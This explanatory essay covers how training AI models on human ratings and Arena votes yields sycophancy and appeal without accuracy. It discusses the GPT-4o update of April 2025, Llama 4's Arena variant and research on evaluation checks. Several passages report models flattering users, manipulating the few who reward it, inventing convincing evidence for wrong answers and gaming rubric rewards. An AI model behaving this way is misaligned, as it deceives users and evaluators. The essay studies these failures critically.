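Accuracy can't counteract this, because both replies are correct. A model that often gets temperatures wrong can gain a lot of reward by getting them right. Once raters can't detect any remaining errors, the easiest way for the model to gain more reward is to make its answers more appealing. Raters may miss many errors, so a model can reach that point while it still makes plenty of mistakes.

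When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. This principle is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Ratings measure how much people like an answer, which may track quality fairly well among answers from a model that hasn't been trained on ratings, but much less well among answers that training has selected for high ratings.

In the standard demonstration, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised a model harder and harder against a reward model. The reward kept rising, but the "true" score peaked and then fell. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that this score came from a second reward model standing in for people. The experiment therefore supports the shape of the curve, but not any estimate of when human readers would notice the decline.

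Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a model agree more with users who are wrong. Light training has this effect if replies that agree earn more reward on average than replies that correct the user. With heavier training, the few replies with the highest rewards matter more. A model that almost never agrees with mistakes won't change much, because training can only favour replies the model sometimes writes.

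A majority of votes for agreement doesn't guarantee that training will make a model agree more. Suppose agreement wins 57% of votes in each of nine kinds of pair and 5% in a tenth, where the mistake is obvious. It wins 52% overall, but its average log-odds are slightly negative because the one large loss outweighs the nine narrow wins. Light training on those votes would make agreement a little rarer.

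Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them all. The endorsements scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions.

They then had another model answer each question several times and kept the answer with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on the questions where the reward favoured it, and rarer on the others, which were the majority. Optimising against a reward model can therefore increase or reduce agreement, although a version that had gone through RLHF was more sycophantic overall than the version before it. The first test used replies written to instructions, which may differ from what a model would say without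 them.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, since another rater may not share the asker's mistake. Lambert (2025) notes in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has suggested much the same. If they are right, evaluators face a trade-off, because the person who asked is also the best judge of whether an answer met their needs. Arena votes and thumbs-up ratings in chatbots both come from the person who asked.

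### GPT-4o's April 2025 update

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to make impulsive decisions. By Sunday the 27th it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

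OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company decided to launch a new version of its model. Tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

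There is little reason to doubt OpenAI's account of its own actions, but it was less sure what had caused the sycophancy. The update combined several changes, including ones involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, and added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have made the model sycophantic when combined. It believed that they had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Memory seemed to make sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

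Thumbs-up data may well have made ChatGPT a flatterer. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came close to saying so when it said the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback". To establish that the data was the cause, OpenAI would have to train the same update with and without the new reward, and neither of its accounts reports such a test.

In Meta's live test, Han and colleagues compared three versions of a model that differed only in how much weight their training gave to predicted hearts. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version, while hearts had 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The middle version got 9.7% more hearts than the first, and its helpfulness score fell only slightly. The third got 28% more hearts than the first, but its helpfulness score fell much further. Safety scores fell by similar amounts in both. When the team optimised too hard for hearts,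 the model started ending its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", presumably because users often leave a heart as they say goodbye.

A reward based on user feedback can make a model's answers gushing on its own, and the effect depends heavily on how much weight that reward gets. Lambert argues that a model trained on several rewards will always optimize for the simplest one, but Meta's middle version suggests that this doesn't always happen.

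*The New York Times* later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. OpenAI says its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. But according to The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's account, the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone did call the update too sycophantic before launch, and managers approved it anyway because people who tried it came back more often.

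People liked the update in a trial but complained about it within days. Lambert raises the possibility that it was a better assistant for most requests and failed only in personal reflection and debate, in which case the average over all users would still look good. The complaints could also have come from repetition, since compliments that are pleasant at first become unpleasant after many of them.

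An average rating can hide much worse behaviour towards a few users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users would reward manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally.

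### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recorded. Users protested, and within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restored GPT-4o for paying customers. He maintained that GPT-5 was better in every respect, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, but many of the people complaining disagreed.

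These users weren't asking for the April update, which OpenAI had already withdrawn. But The Decoder reports that the version OpenAI went back to had problems with sycophancy too.

People may have protested because they had become dependent on the model. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, writes that people had used their favourite models as therapists, friends and romantic partners. Altman called the sudden removal "a mistake" because of such attachments, according to *GPT-4o is back in ChatGPT*, a news digest. Someone can be strongly attached to a model that is bad for them. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who received approval were keener to return and less willing to repair their relationships.

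The other reading is that people understood what they wanted and had good reasons to prefer GPT-4o. OpenAI (2026) says users told the company that they liked the model's warmth and conversational style and needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model. A novelist may reasonably want a warmer collaborator than an accountant does. Some complaints were about the system introduced with GPT-5 that automatically chose a model for each request, rather than about personality. That system disrupted routines people had built around particular models.

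Some users probably valued GPT-4o for its warmth and others for its approval. A fair way to tell them apart would be to offer a model that is just as warm but corrects users when they are wrong. It should satisfy the users who wanted warmth but not those who wanted approval.

OpenAI then did a rough version of this. It said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had more personality and more ways to adjust their style, as ITPro reports. By the time OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to Fortune (2026). This is only limited evidence for the second reading, because only paying customers could choose GPT-4o, and some may have switched because the new models were more capable. There was also a second protest, and 0.1% is still a lot of people, since 0.1% of the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT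 had in April 2025 would be half a million.

### Llama 4 on Arena

Meta released its Llama 4 models in the same month as OpenAI's failed update. In the announcement, which Willison reproduced, Meta said that an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1,417 on LMArena, as Arena was then called. That score put it in second place. LMArena then explained, in a statement Willison also quoted, that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. The Decoder reported that when LMArena added the version people could download, it ranked 32nd.

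heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena didn't specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had correctly labelled the entry as experimental. But Meta didn't say that the score belonged to a different model from the one it was giving away.

With style control on, the experimental version fell only from second to fifth, according to The Decoder, so length and formatting probably explain only part of its advantage over the released model. Its cheerful tone may explain some more, since it also fell when Arena's researchers corrected for tone. It may also have deserved some of its votes because it was better to talk to. The 30-place gap makes the difference look somewhat larger than it was, because many models on the ranking had nearly the same score.

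Llama 4's ranking came from votes for an experimental version. Even if every vote was deserved, people who downloaded Llama 4 because of its ranking got a different model. An evaluator can prevent this by testing the exact version that users will get.

### Lucky variants and pleasing variants

A few weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena in the run-up to Llama 4, or 43 including those on the image ranking. Google had tested ten. Developers didn't have to publish the scores of variants they dropped. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google and has its own models on Arena. However, they disclosed this, and their count of Meta's variants doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

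The highest of many scores is too high on average, even if every variant is equally good. To demonstrate this, the team entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer allowed to publish only the higher score can still benefit from that noise.

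The benefit can be estimated from the copies' intervals, which extended about 21 points either way. That implies a standard error of about 11. With that much noise, the luckiest of 27 identical copies would score about two standard errors, or roughly 20 points, above its true strength.

Singh and colleagues estimated larger gains from a simulation, but two of their figures are hard to reconcile. They give about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 for 20 variants in another. Arena objected that these numbers depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. It put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain shrinks to zero as new votes come in. If Arena pools the old and new votes, 3,000 new votes would cut the gain to about five or six points, and 27,000 would cut it to about one.

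Arena seems to be right about luck. But a variant can also come first because voters like it more, and fresh votes won't correct that, since they come from the same kind of voter with the same tastes. In this invented example, a developer tests several variants of a model whose true score is 1,200, and one of them gets 1,220:

| Why it scored 1,220 | Score after many fresh votes | Oven temperatures it gets right |
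|---|---|---|
| It was lucky | 1,200 | 80% |
| It is more accurate | 1,220 | 86% |
| It flatters people more | 1,220 | 80% |

New votes can show which variant was lucky, but not which was accurate and which was flattering. The last column can show that, but it requires someone to check the temperatures. If every developer chose its most flattering variant, the ranking wouldn't show it, because a change shared by all the models cancels out.

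Arena says that any sizeable gain from testing variants must come from "substantial model improvements". It made the same case more openly in a statement quoted by The Decoder, calling it "a positive thing" to help models optimise for millions of people's preferences. That is fair if the aim is a model that people enjoy talking to, but 27 attempts at pleasing voters make the ranking less informative about which model is most capable or most truthful.

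Singh and colleagues also tested what developers can gain from Arena's data. They trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of material, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of it. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not improve, at 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively.

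Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses an LLM judge, not people, to pick the winner. It is also not very surprising that training on conversations didn't raise scores on a test of knowledge. The copies trained on Arena data may have become more useful for the kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask, which would be a real but narrow improvement. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 came up again word for word in January, so a developer with recent data also knows some of next month's questions.

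### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model right more often or only more convincing. The models either answered questions about a long passage and argued for their answers, or wrote short programs. People had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and earned more if they judged correctly.

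For the passages, the researchers trained one model against a reward model built on Arena votes and another against a reward model built for the task. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because people who check code tend to write easy tests. Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, but approval rose:

| Setting | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
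|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward from Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, reward built for the task | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the models invented more believable evidence for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the human judges wrote. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they weren't trying less hard.

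*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found serious problems in the original study's code. The code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained, and the reward models never saw the passages. A model that can't find the right answer, and whose reward doesn't depend on finding it, can increase its reward only by arguing better. In a rerun of the original setup, the model ended up choosing the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

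The critics then repeated the experiment with Arena-based rewards and a newer model that reasoned before answering. They gave both this model and the reward model the full passage, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from having the text.

Chandna and colleagues fixed only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the part with human judges. The programming result is probably more reliable, although the software had cut off about a third of those prompts too. Wen and colleagues replied that they left the passage out deliberately, because people with little time can't check long documents either. That is a fair point about people, but their paper hadn't mentioned this reason and had presented the setup as ordinary practice.

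The 2024 result therefore shouldn't be cited as proof that RLHF normally teaches models to mislead. Its critics do accept that optimising for feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and one of them, Micah Carroll, also worked on the study of simulated thumbs-up ratings. Together, the two experiments suggest that the outcome depends on whether the reward distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Being right was the easiest way to earn approval when the passage was available, but without it the model could earn approval only by sounding right.

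### What laboratories do differently

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to take its testers' impressions more seriously and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release. These changes are sensible because in April 2025 the testers noticed something that the metrics didn't show.

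In its first account, OpenAI said it planned to give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction". This plan is harder to judge. Long-term measures avoid rewarding compliments that please users only briefly. But if the measure is whether people come back, it has the same weakness as the thumbs-up button, because return visits reportedly favoured the sycophantic version.

OpenAI still uses people's reactions to shape its models' tone. According to its 2026 release notes for GPT-5.3 Instant, the update "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and conversational flow, which OpenAI describes as problems that don't always show up in benchmarks. It would be hard to avoid using such feedback, since tone has no set of correct answers to check against. Letting users choose a style means that one default personality no longer has to suit everyone, although some people will presumably choose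 a flattering style.

Arena also said it would mark a released model's score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in if the developer had tested more than ten variants at once. Fresh votes can correct a score that was high by luck, but they don't address the problem of variants chosen to please voters. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a limit on private variants, perhaps three at a time, and permanent publication of every score. If all 27 scores were public, readers could at least see how many variants the developer had tried before choosing one.

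A more direct remedy is to change the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty whenever a model agrees with a false claim. They calculate the smallest penalty that would keep training from increasing such agreement, so that the rest of what the model learns from the ratings changes as little as possible. They haven't trained a model this way, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The method needs a program that can recognise this agreement, which is often only implied. If the program makes mistakes, a model trained against it may learn to exploit them, as it can with flaws in the ratings.

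## Checking ratings against other evidence

More votes wouldn't have told OpenAI or Meta whether people liked their models for good reasons. To find out whether the output people like is also better, an evaluator needs evidence other than votes. There are six main ways to get it:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying facts | False claims that voters overlooked | Little with software, a lot by hand | Whether a true answer is any use |
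| Task outcomes | Whether the job got done | A task with a clear end, and sometimes a long wait | How clear or pleasant the help was |
| Expert critique with reasons | Faults that others can't spot or name | Several dollars per comparison | What the intended readers enjoy |
| Stated criteria | Which qualities an output has | Hours of writing and training | Merits that nobody listed |
| A later judgment | Appeal that wears off, advice that turns out badly | Paying people twice, and losing some of them | Faults that stay hidden |
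| Sets of outputs | Repetition | Far more reading per vote | Which single output is best |

### Verifying facts

Citations can reveal a gap between votes and accuracy because few people click on them. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on answers from models that search the web. For roughly 800 conversations, they used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. Answers with more supporting citations won more often (coefficient 0.285), but so did answers with more irrelevant citations (0.273). Voters apparently rewarded answers for having citations and seldom checked what the cited pages said.

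This is a correlation, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have appealed to raters for other reasons. More expert readers also seem less impressed by extra citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, 102 researchers compared answers to scientific questions. Extra citations slightly lowered an answer's chance of winning, by 3.5 percentage points per standard deviation, while a wider range of sources raised it by 1.8 points.

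### Arena's factuality ranking

On 14 July 2026, Arena launched a ranking that combines votes with fact-checking. It covers text and search, and visitors have to switch it on.

Arena takes a random sample of past comparisons, splits each answer into claims, and keeps those that can be checked on the web. AI search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the "factuality battle", and a bigger gap counts as a stronger win. If only one answer makes checkable claims, it ties when they are broadly true and loses when they are broadly false.

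Arena then finds the set of scores that best fits both the votes and the factuality results, weighting votes at 75% and factuality at 25%. Suppose there are only two models, A and B, and A wins 60% of votes but averages 40% in the factuality battles. The combined figure is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%, so A's lead shrinks from 70 points to 35. If votes and factuality were weighted equally, the two models would tie.

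By launch, Arena had checked over two million claims. About 87% of those in ordinary chats were true. Answers averaged five claims each, and if errors were spread randomly, about half of five-claim answers would contain at least one. Errors probably cluster, so the share with an error would be lower.

The preference and factuality scores are positively but weakly correlated, and Arena calls the signals "largely orthogonal". Most of the models that voters liked best lose points as the weight on factuality rises. OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models rise or stay level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fall or stay level. Meta's muse-spark-1.1 and Baidu's ernie-5.1 fall heavily. The trend over time matters more than this order, which will have changed because developers have released newer models since July. Preference scores had been climbing at nearly every company,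 but only OpenAI had steadily improved in factuality too. Google's most factual models were still the old Gemini 2.5 series.

The weak correlation between Arena's preference ratings and factuality is some of the best evidence that models can become better liked without becoming more accurate. But part of it comes from how Arena defines factuality. A model that gives no information scores well because it makes no false claims, and voters rightly dislike it. Arena acknowledges in *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) that its checking is "very pedantic" and that a ranking based on factuality alone would favour useless answers.

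The average also treats every claim as equally important. The warm reply to the baker makes one false claim, that 400 °F is right, and perhaps three true ones about steam, scoring and cooling, so it averages 75%. With nine more true baking tips it would average 92%, but the baker would still set the oven too low. An evaluator who uses this method should probably mark the claims that the user will act on and report those separately.

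### Task outcomes

Customer service has outcomes that software can check, such as whether the agent changed the right booking. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, had AI agents handle airline and retail requests from simulated customers. Three people then rated 150 of the transcripts without knowing which agent had produced each one. They agreed well with one another, but the agent had failed the customer's task in 57.5% of the conversations they rated as satisfying, almost the same as the 57.3% failure rate in the whole sample. Satisfaction ratings therefore did not predict whether the agent had succeeded, and neither did ratings of clarity and helpfulness.

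One agent's transcript broke off in the middle of the task and scored zero for success. Human raters gave it 4.6 out of 7, the highest rating of any of the deliberately weakened versions.

The raters weren't the customers, and a real customer would eventually notice that the refund hadn't arrived. The researchers also found that an LLM judge did much better when it could see the goal and what the agent had actually done. Its ranking of 25 agent set-ups correlated 0.94 with their true success rates. But when two agents were nearly equal, as they are in most release decisions, it picked the worse one 31% of the time, compared with under 1% when they were far apart.

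Outcome measures can be badly designed too. Since June 2026 Arena has ranked agents partly on users' behaviour, including how well a model responds to correction. According to Arena, until 30 September that score counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. This gave a model more chances to earn credit the more mistakes it made, and none if it got everything right the first time. Arena now judges every turn it can.

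Outcome measures also leave out what it was like for the user to work with the AI. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) tested coding agents with real users and found that their satisfaction didn't always match benchmark results. Users were less satisfied with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4, and sent it 32% fewer messages, often because they had given up. A benchmark run without users can't measure whether they would lose patience with an agent.

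### Expert critique

*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) compared experts' judgments with other people's ratings of answers about problems such as a partner tracking someone through their phone, where mistakes are dangerous. Specialists marked answers as perfect or flawed. Other participants rated how confident they felt about following each answer and how difficult it would be, and their ratings didn't differ significantly between perfect and flawed answers. The participants agreed poorly with one another, so the study could have missed a small difference, but their ratings clearly weren't a reliable way to spot flawed answers.

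When people judge fiction, their reasons are often more useful than their preferences. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, general readers mostly said they chose a passage because it "flows well" or was easier to follow. Experts often named the same traits as each other, in both praise and complaints.

Readers' reasons can also show that they agree more than their votes suggest. The seven students in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* hardly agreed on their favourites, but in one pair all seven thought the same story showed more empathy. They gave that empathy different weight, and two preferred the other story. Explanations were optional, and the students wrote only 112 for 420 readings of a pair, so an evaluator who wants reasons should require them.

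Expert readers make mistakes as well. In 1975 somebody retyped Jerzy Kosinski's *Steps*, which had won the National Book Award, and sent it to publishers under another name. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) recounts that Houghton Mifflin turned it down while expressing "admiration for writing and style". Publishers also reject books for commercial reasons, so the rejection doesn't prove that the readers misjudged the prose. An evaluator who asks professionals "Would you publish this?" may therefore learn more about the market than about the writing.

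### Scoring by stated criteria

A list of criteria makes judgments easier to compare and explain, but reaching a shared understanding of it takes work. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses creative writing that 11 professionals scored from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional resonance, after eight hours of paid training each. The benchmark kept only pairs where at least two of three scorers agreed and the scores differed by at least one point. This gives a clean test for LLM judges but leaves out the pairs on which people's tastes differ most.

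Aleman Manzanarez and colleagues tried their 15-question form on very short stories. It includes questions about originality, effect on the reader and commercial potential. Readers scored stories by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) only slightly above those by a much older model. The sample was small, and with a gap that slight, the form may not reliably distinguish two current models.

Criteria become less reliable once a developer trains a model to meet them. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to answer medical questions, rewarding its answers for each checklist item they satisfied. Three leading AI models then compared its answers with the original model's. They preferred its answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the checklist, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when not given it.

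On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. The researchers think the checklists were partly responsible. About 90% of the checklists' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and under 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted material. It's easy to list what a good answer should mention, but nearly impossible to anticipate every way it could go wrong.

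All the judges were models, so this doesn't show what doctors would prefer. The trained model also kept improving on HealthBench, a separate set of medical checklists written by doctors, but those also mostly reward answers for what they include. The risk is smaller for an evaluator who only scores finished outputs than for a developer who trains on the scores, although developers can train on any checklist once it is public.

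A checklist for fiction can also be too narrow. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* quotes Zou and Xu, who argue that a rubric fixes its dimensions in advance, while good creative work may succeed in a way the evaluator never anticipated. For example, an item for "vivid description" would count against a story written in a deliberately flat style. Leaving a blank space for other merits helps a little, if someone reads the responses.

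### Judging again later

Some advice sounds good until people act on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with 200 people who used a shopping chatbot to choose a product that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Half used a chatbot trained on ratings given straight after a conversation. The others used one trained on ratings given after the rater had seen a simulated outcome. In both cases, a larger AI model had supplied the training ratings. The participants rated the chatbot once after deciding, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement:

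| | First rating (out of 5) | Rating after the outcome | Buyers' regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Trained on ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

An ordinary evaluation would have used only the first column and shown a tie. The first chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked, so users were satisfied with the conversation but made bad purchases.

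Information, rather than time, changed people's minds here. A story has no hidden outcome to discover, so a second reading tests something else, such as whether its charm lasts. In a study by Meskin and colleagues, students liked Kinkade's paintings less the more they saw them.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long study in which people felt happier after talking to an AI that sought a close relationship than after talking to one that avoided it. This boost in mood shrank with each session, and their longer-term wellbeing didn't improve. Their attachment persisted even as their enjoyment declined.

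### Judging sets

Finding repetition requires comparing a model's outputs with one another. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, D K and Hatzel (2026) showed people three stories written from the same prompt and asked which of two had a narrative more similar to the third, the reference. The human stories came from a Reddit writing forum. When the reference came from a model, people picked a story by a different model over a human one 91% of the time. When the reference was human, they still picked the model's story over another human's in 73% of judgments, though this result covers only 11 sets of stories.

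The two annotators agreed on 86 of the 100 sets, a far higher rate than is usual when readers judge which story is better. It seems easier to judge whether two stories are alike than which is better. Automated comparisons of 10 models gave the same general result. Neither raising the randomness nor telling a model what to avoid helped much.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the models, because different people wrote the human stories while each model wrote all of its own, and one novelist's stories might also resemble each other. But it's the right comparison for a reader choosing between a magazine with many authors and an app with one model. It shows only that the model's stories are alike, so an evaluator still has to find out whether readers mind.

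### AutoEval, a copy of the voters

On 30 July 2026, two weeks after its factuality ranking, Arena launched AutoEval, which scores a new model before people have voted on it. AutoEval uses a reward model trained on millions of past votes. The new model answers real prompts that other models have answered, and the reward model estimates how likely people would be to prefer each answer. These estimates replace votes in the usual ranking formula. The process takes less than an hour, and Arena labels the scores until human votes arrive.

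AutoEval predicts the votes very well. Arena trained a version on data up to the end of April 2026 and tested it on models released afterwards. Its ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes. When two models were more than 10 points apart, AutoEval picked the right one over 90% of the time. A developer with 20 candidate versions could sensibly use it to choose three for human testing.

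AutoEval's 0.98 agreement with the votes does not confirm that the voters were right, because the reward model succeeds by matching them. If voters tend to believe a confident wrong answer about oven temperatures, the reward model will score better by favouring that answer too.

AutoEval can still catch some problems. If a group of fans flooded the site with votes for one new model, its live score would rise well above its AutoEval score. But AutoEval can't detect a bias that past voters shared, or a model's habit of telling the same story. It may also become outdated, since Arena says that people's preferences are "a moving target". A reward model trained in April won't reflect that users got tired of a phrase in June.

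A reward model can also add its own biases. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *CHARM* that reward models gave some models' answers disproportionately high scores, and they used Arena's rankings to correct this. The correction brings the reward model's scores closer to the voters' preferences, which is useful for prediction but doesn't make the scores any more independent of those voters.

### Why preferences still matter

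The checks can't replace the votes everywhere, because each check works only where someone can define success. That is easy for a refund, which either arrives or doesn't, but nobody can say what outcome would show that a poem had worked. Even where outcomes exist, they may not be known until long after the company has to choose a model.

There are too few experts to fill the gap. Replacing votes with a fixed list of criteria would give developers a new target, with the results that Mahmoud and colleagues describe.

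Votes also contain information that the checks lack, because voters know what they were trying to find out. In the Search Arena study, experts agreed with the original voters on 68% of clear choices in a small sample. Voters were presumably wrong in some of the other cases, but not necessarily in all of them. A check is most useful when it tests a specific doubt about the votes, such as whether people missed false claims or would tire of the style.

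### A worked plan

In this invented example, a company's app sends subscribers a short story every evening. The company is deciding whether to replace its current model, A, with a new one, B.

The company picks 40 prompts that subscribers have sent, leaving out any that name the characters. Each model writes one story of about 600 words per prompt, with the settings the app would use, and nobody picks the best of several attempts. The developers of B don't see the prompts beforehand.

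Readers see two stories for the same prompt and answer "Which would you rather have received?", then "Which is better written?", then "Why?" General readers and experts get the same questions in the same order, so that a difference between the groups can't come from the wording.

Two hundred subscribers each judge four pairs, which gives 800 votes, or 20 per prompt. Eight experts, including editors, critics and translators, each judge 20 pairs, which gives 160 votes, or four per prompt.

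**Margin of error.** If all 800 votes were independent, the margin would be about 3.5 percentage points. They aren't, because B will do better on some prompts than others. If its true share of votes typically varies by 15 points from prompt to prompt, the variance of the overall result is:

0.15²/40 + (0.25 − 0.15²)/800 ≈ 0.00085

Multiplying the standard error of 0.029 by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Collecting ten times as many votes on the same prompts would reduce the margin only to about 5 points. Spreading the original 800 votes over 80 prompts would reduce it slightly more and cost much less. For the experts, whose verdicts should vary more between prompts, the margin is about 10 points.

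The company hides the models' names, puts the stories in the same plain layout and randomly chooses which side each one appears on. It also checks that the stories match in length, so it doesn't need style control. Each subscriber also gets a fifth pair in which one story has its paragraphs in the wrong order. The company excludes votes on this pair from the results and uses them to check which subscribers were reading.

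**Repeat reading.** A week later, the subscribers judge their four pairs again with the sides swapped.

To check for repetition, the company asks sixty other subscribers to read ten stories by A and ten by B, all from different prompts, and say which model they would rather have for the next month. It also counts characters' names, using the formula from Mozo Quesada and colleagues, and asks two people to list how each story ends without telling them which model wrote it.

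At the rates that Chakrabarty and colleagues paid, all this reading would cost roughly $4,700. Before the reading starts, the company writes down that it will follow the ten-story comparison if that conflicts with the single-story votes, because subscribers get a story every day. If the company decided after seeing the results, it could pick whichever check favoured the model it already liked.

These are the answers to the first question:

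| | Share choosing B | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers, first reading | 58% | 6 points |
| Subscribers, a week later (150 returned) | 55% | 6 points |
| Experts | 38% | 10 points |
| Subscribers comparing ten stories from each | 33% | 12 points |

B wins the general vote, but loses with the experts and with people who read ten stories. The counts suggest why. Each model's stories have 80 named characters. In B's, 16 are called Elara, 12 are called Elias and the other 52 names are all different, so the chance that two characters share a name is:

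(16 × 15 + 12 × 11)/(80 × 79) ≈ 5.9%

For A it is 0.3%. Fourteen of B's 40 stories also end with someone finding a letter from a dead relative, compared with three of A's.

The two losses may have the same cause. Each expert read 20 of B's stories, while each subscriber in the main vote read four, so the experts had more chances to get tired of the letters. B won 14 of the 32 votes on the experts' first four pairs (44%) and 47 of the other 128 (37%). There are too few votes to show whether the experts objected to B's prose or to its repetition, but the experts' written reasons might.

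The second reading is less worrying. Among the subscribers who returned, B's share fell from 58% to 55%, which is within the margin of error of about four points. They repeated 72% of their own choices, while two different subscribers agreed only about 56% of the time, so much of the disagreement between subscribers was probably a matter of taste.

The company can defend some claims about these results but not others:

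| Claim | Can the company make it? |
|---|---|
| "In blind comparisons on 40 prompts, B's story won 58% of subscribers' votes, with a margin of 6 points." | Yes, if it reports the other results alongside. |
| "58% of subscribers prefer B." | No. These are votes, and one person could vote for both models. |
| "B writes better stories." | No. The experts disagreed, and B's stories repeat each other. |
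| "Experts have shown that A is the better writer." | No. Eight experts preferred A's stories, perhaps because they had read so many of B's. |
| "People tire of B's stories within a week." | No. The drop on second reading could be chance. |
| "Subscribers who read ten stories from each model chose A two to one." | Yes, with the number of readers and the margin. |

Under the rule it wrote down, the company keeps A. It could try to fix B by keeping a list of names and endings that B has already used, but the changed B would be a different system, so the 58% wouldn't apply and the company would have to test it again on new prompts. If the company sold single stories for birthdays instead of sending one every evening, B might be the better choice even without the fix.
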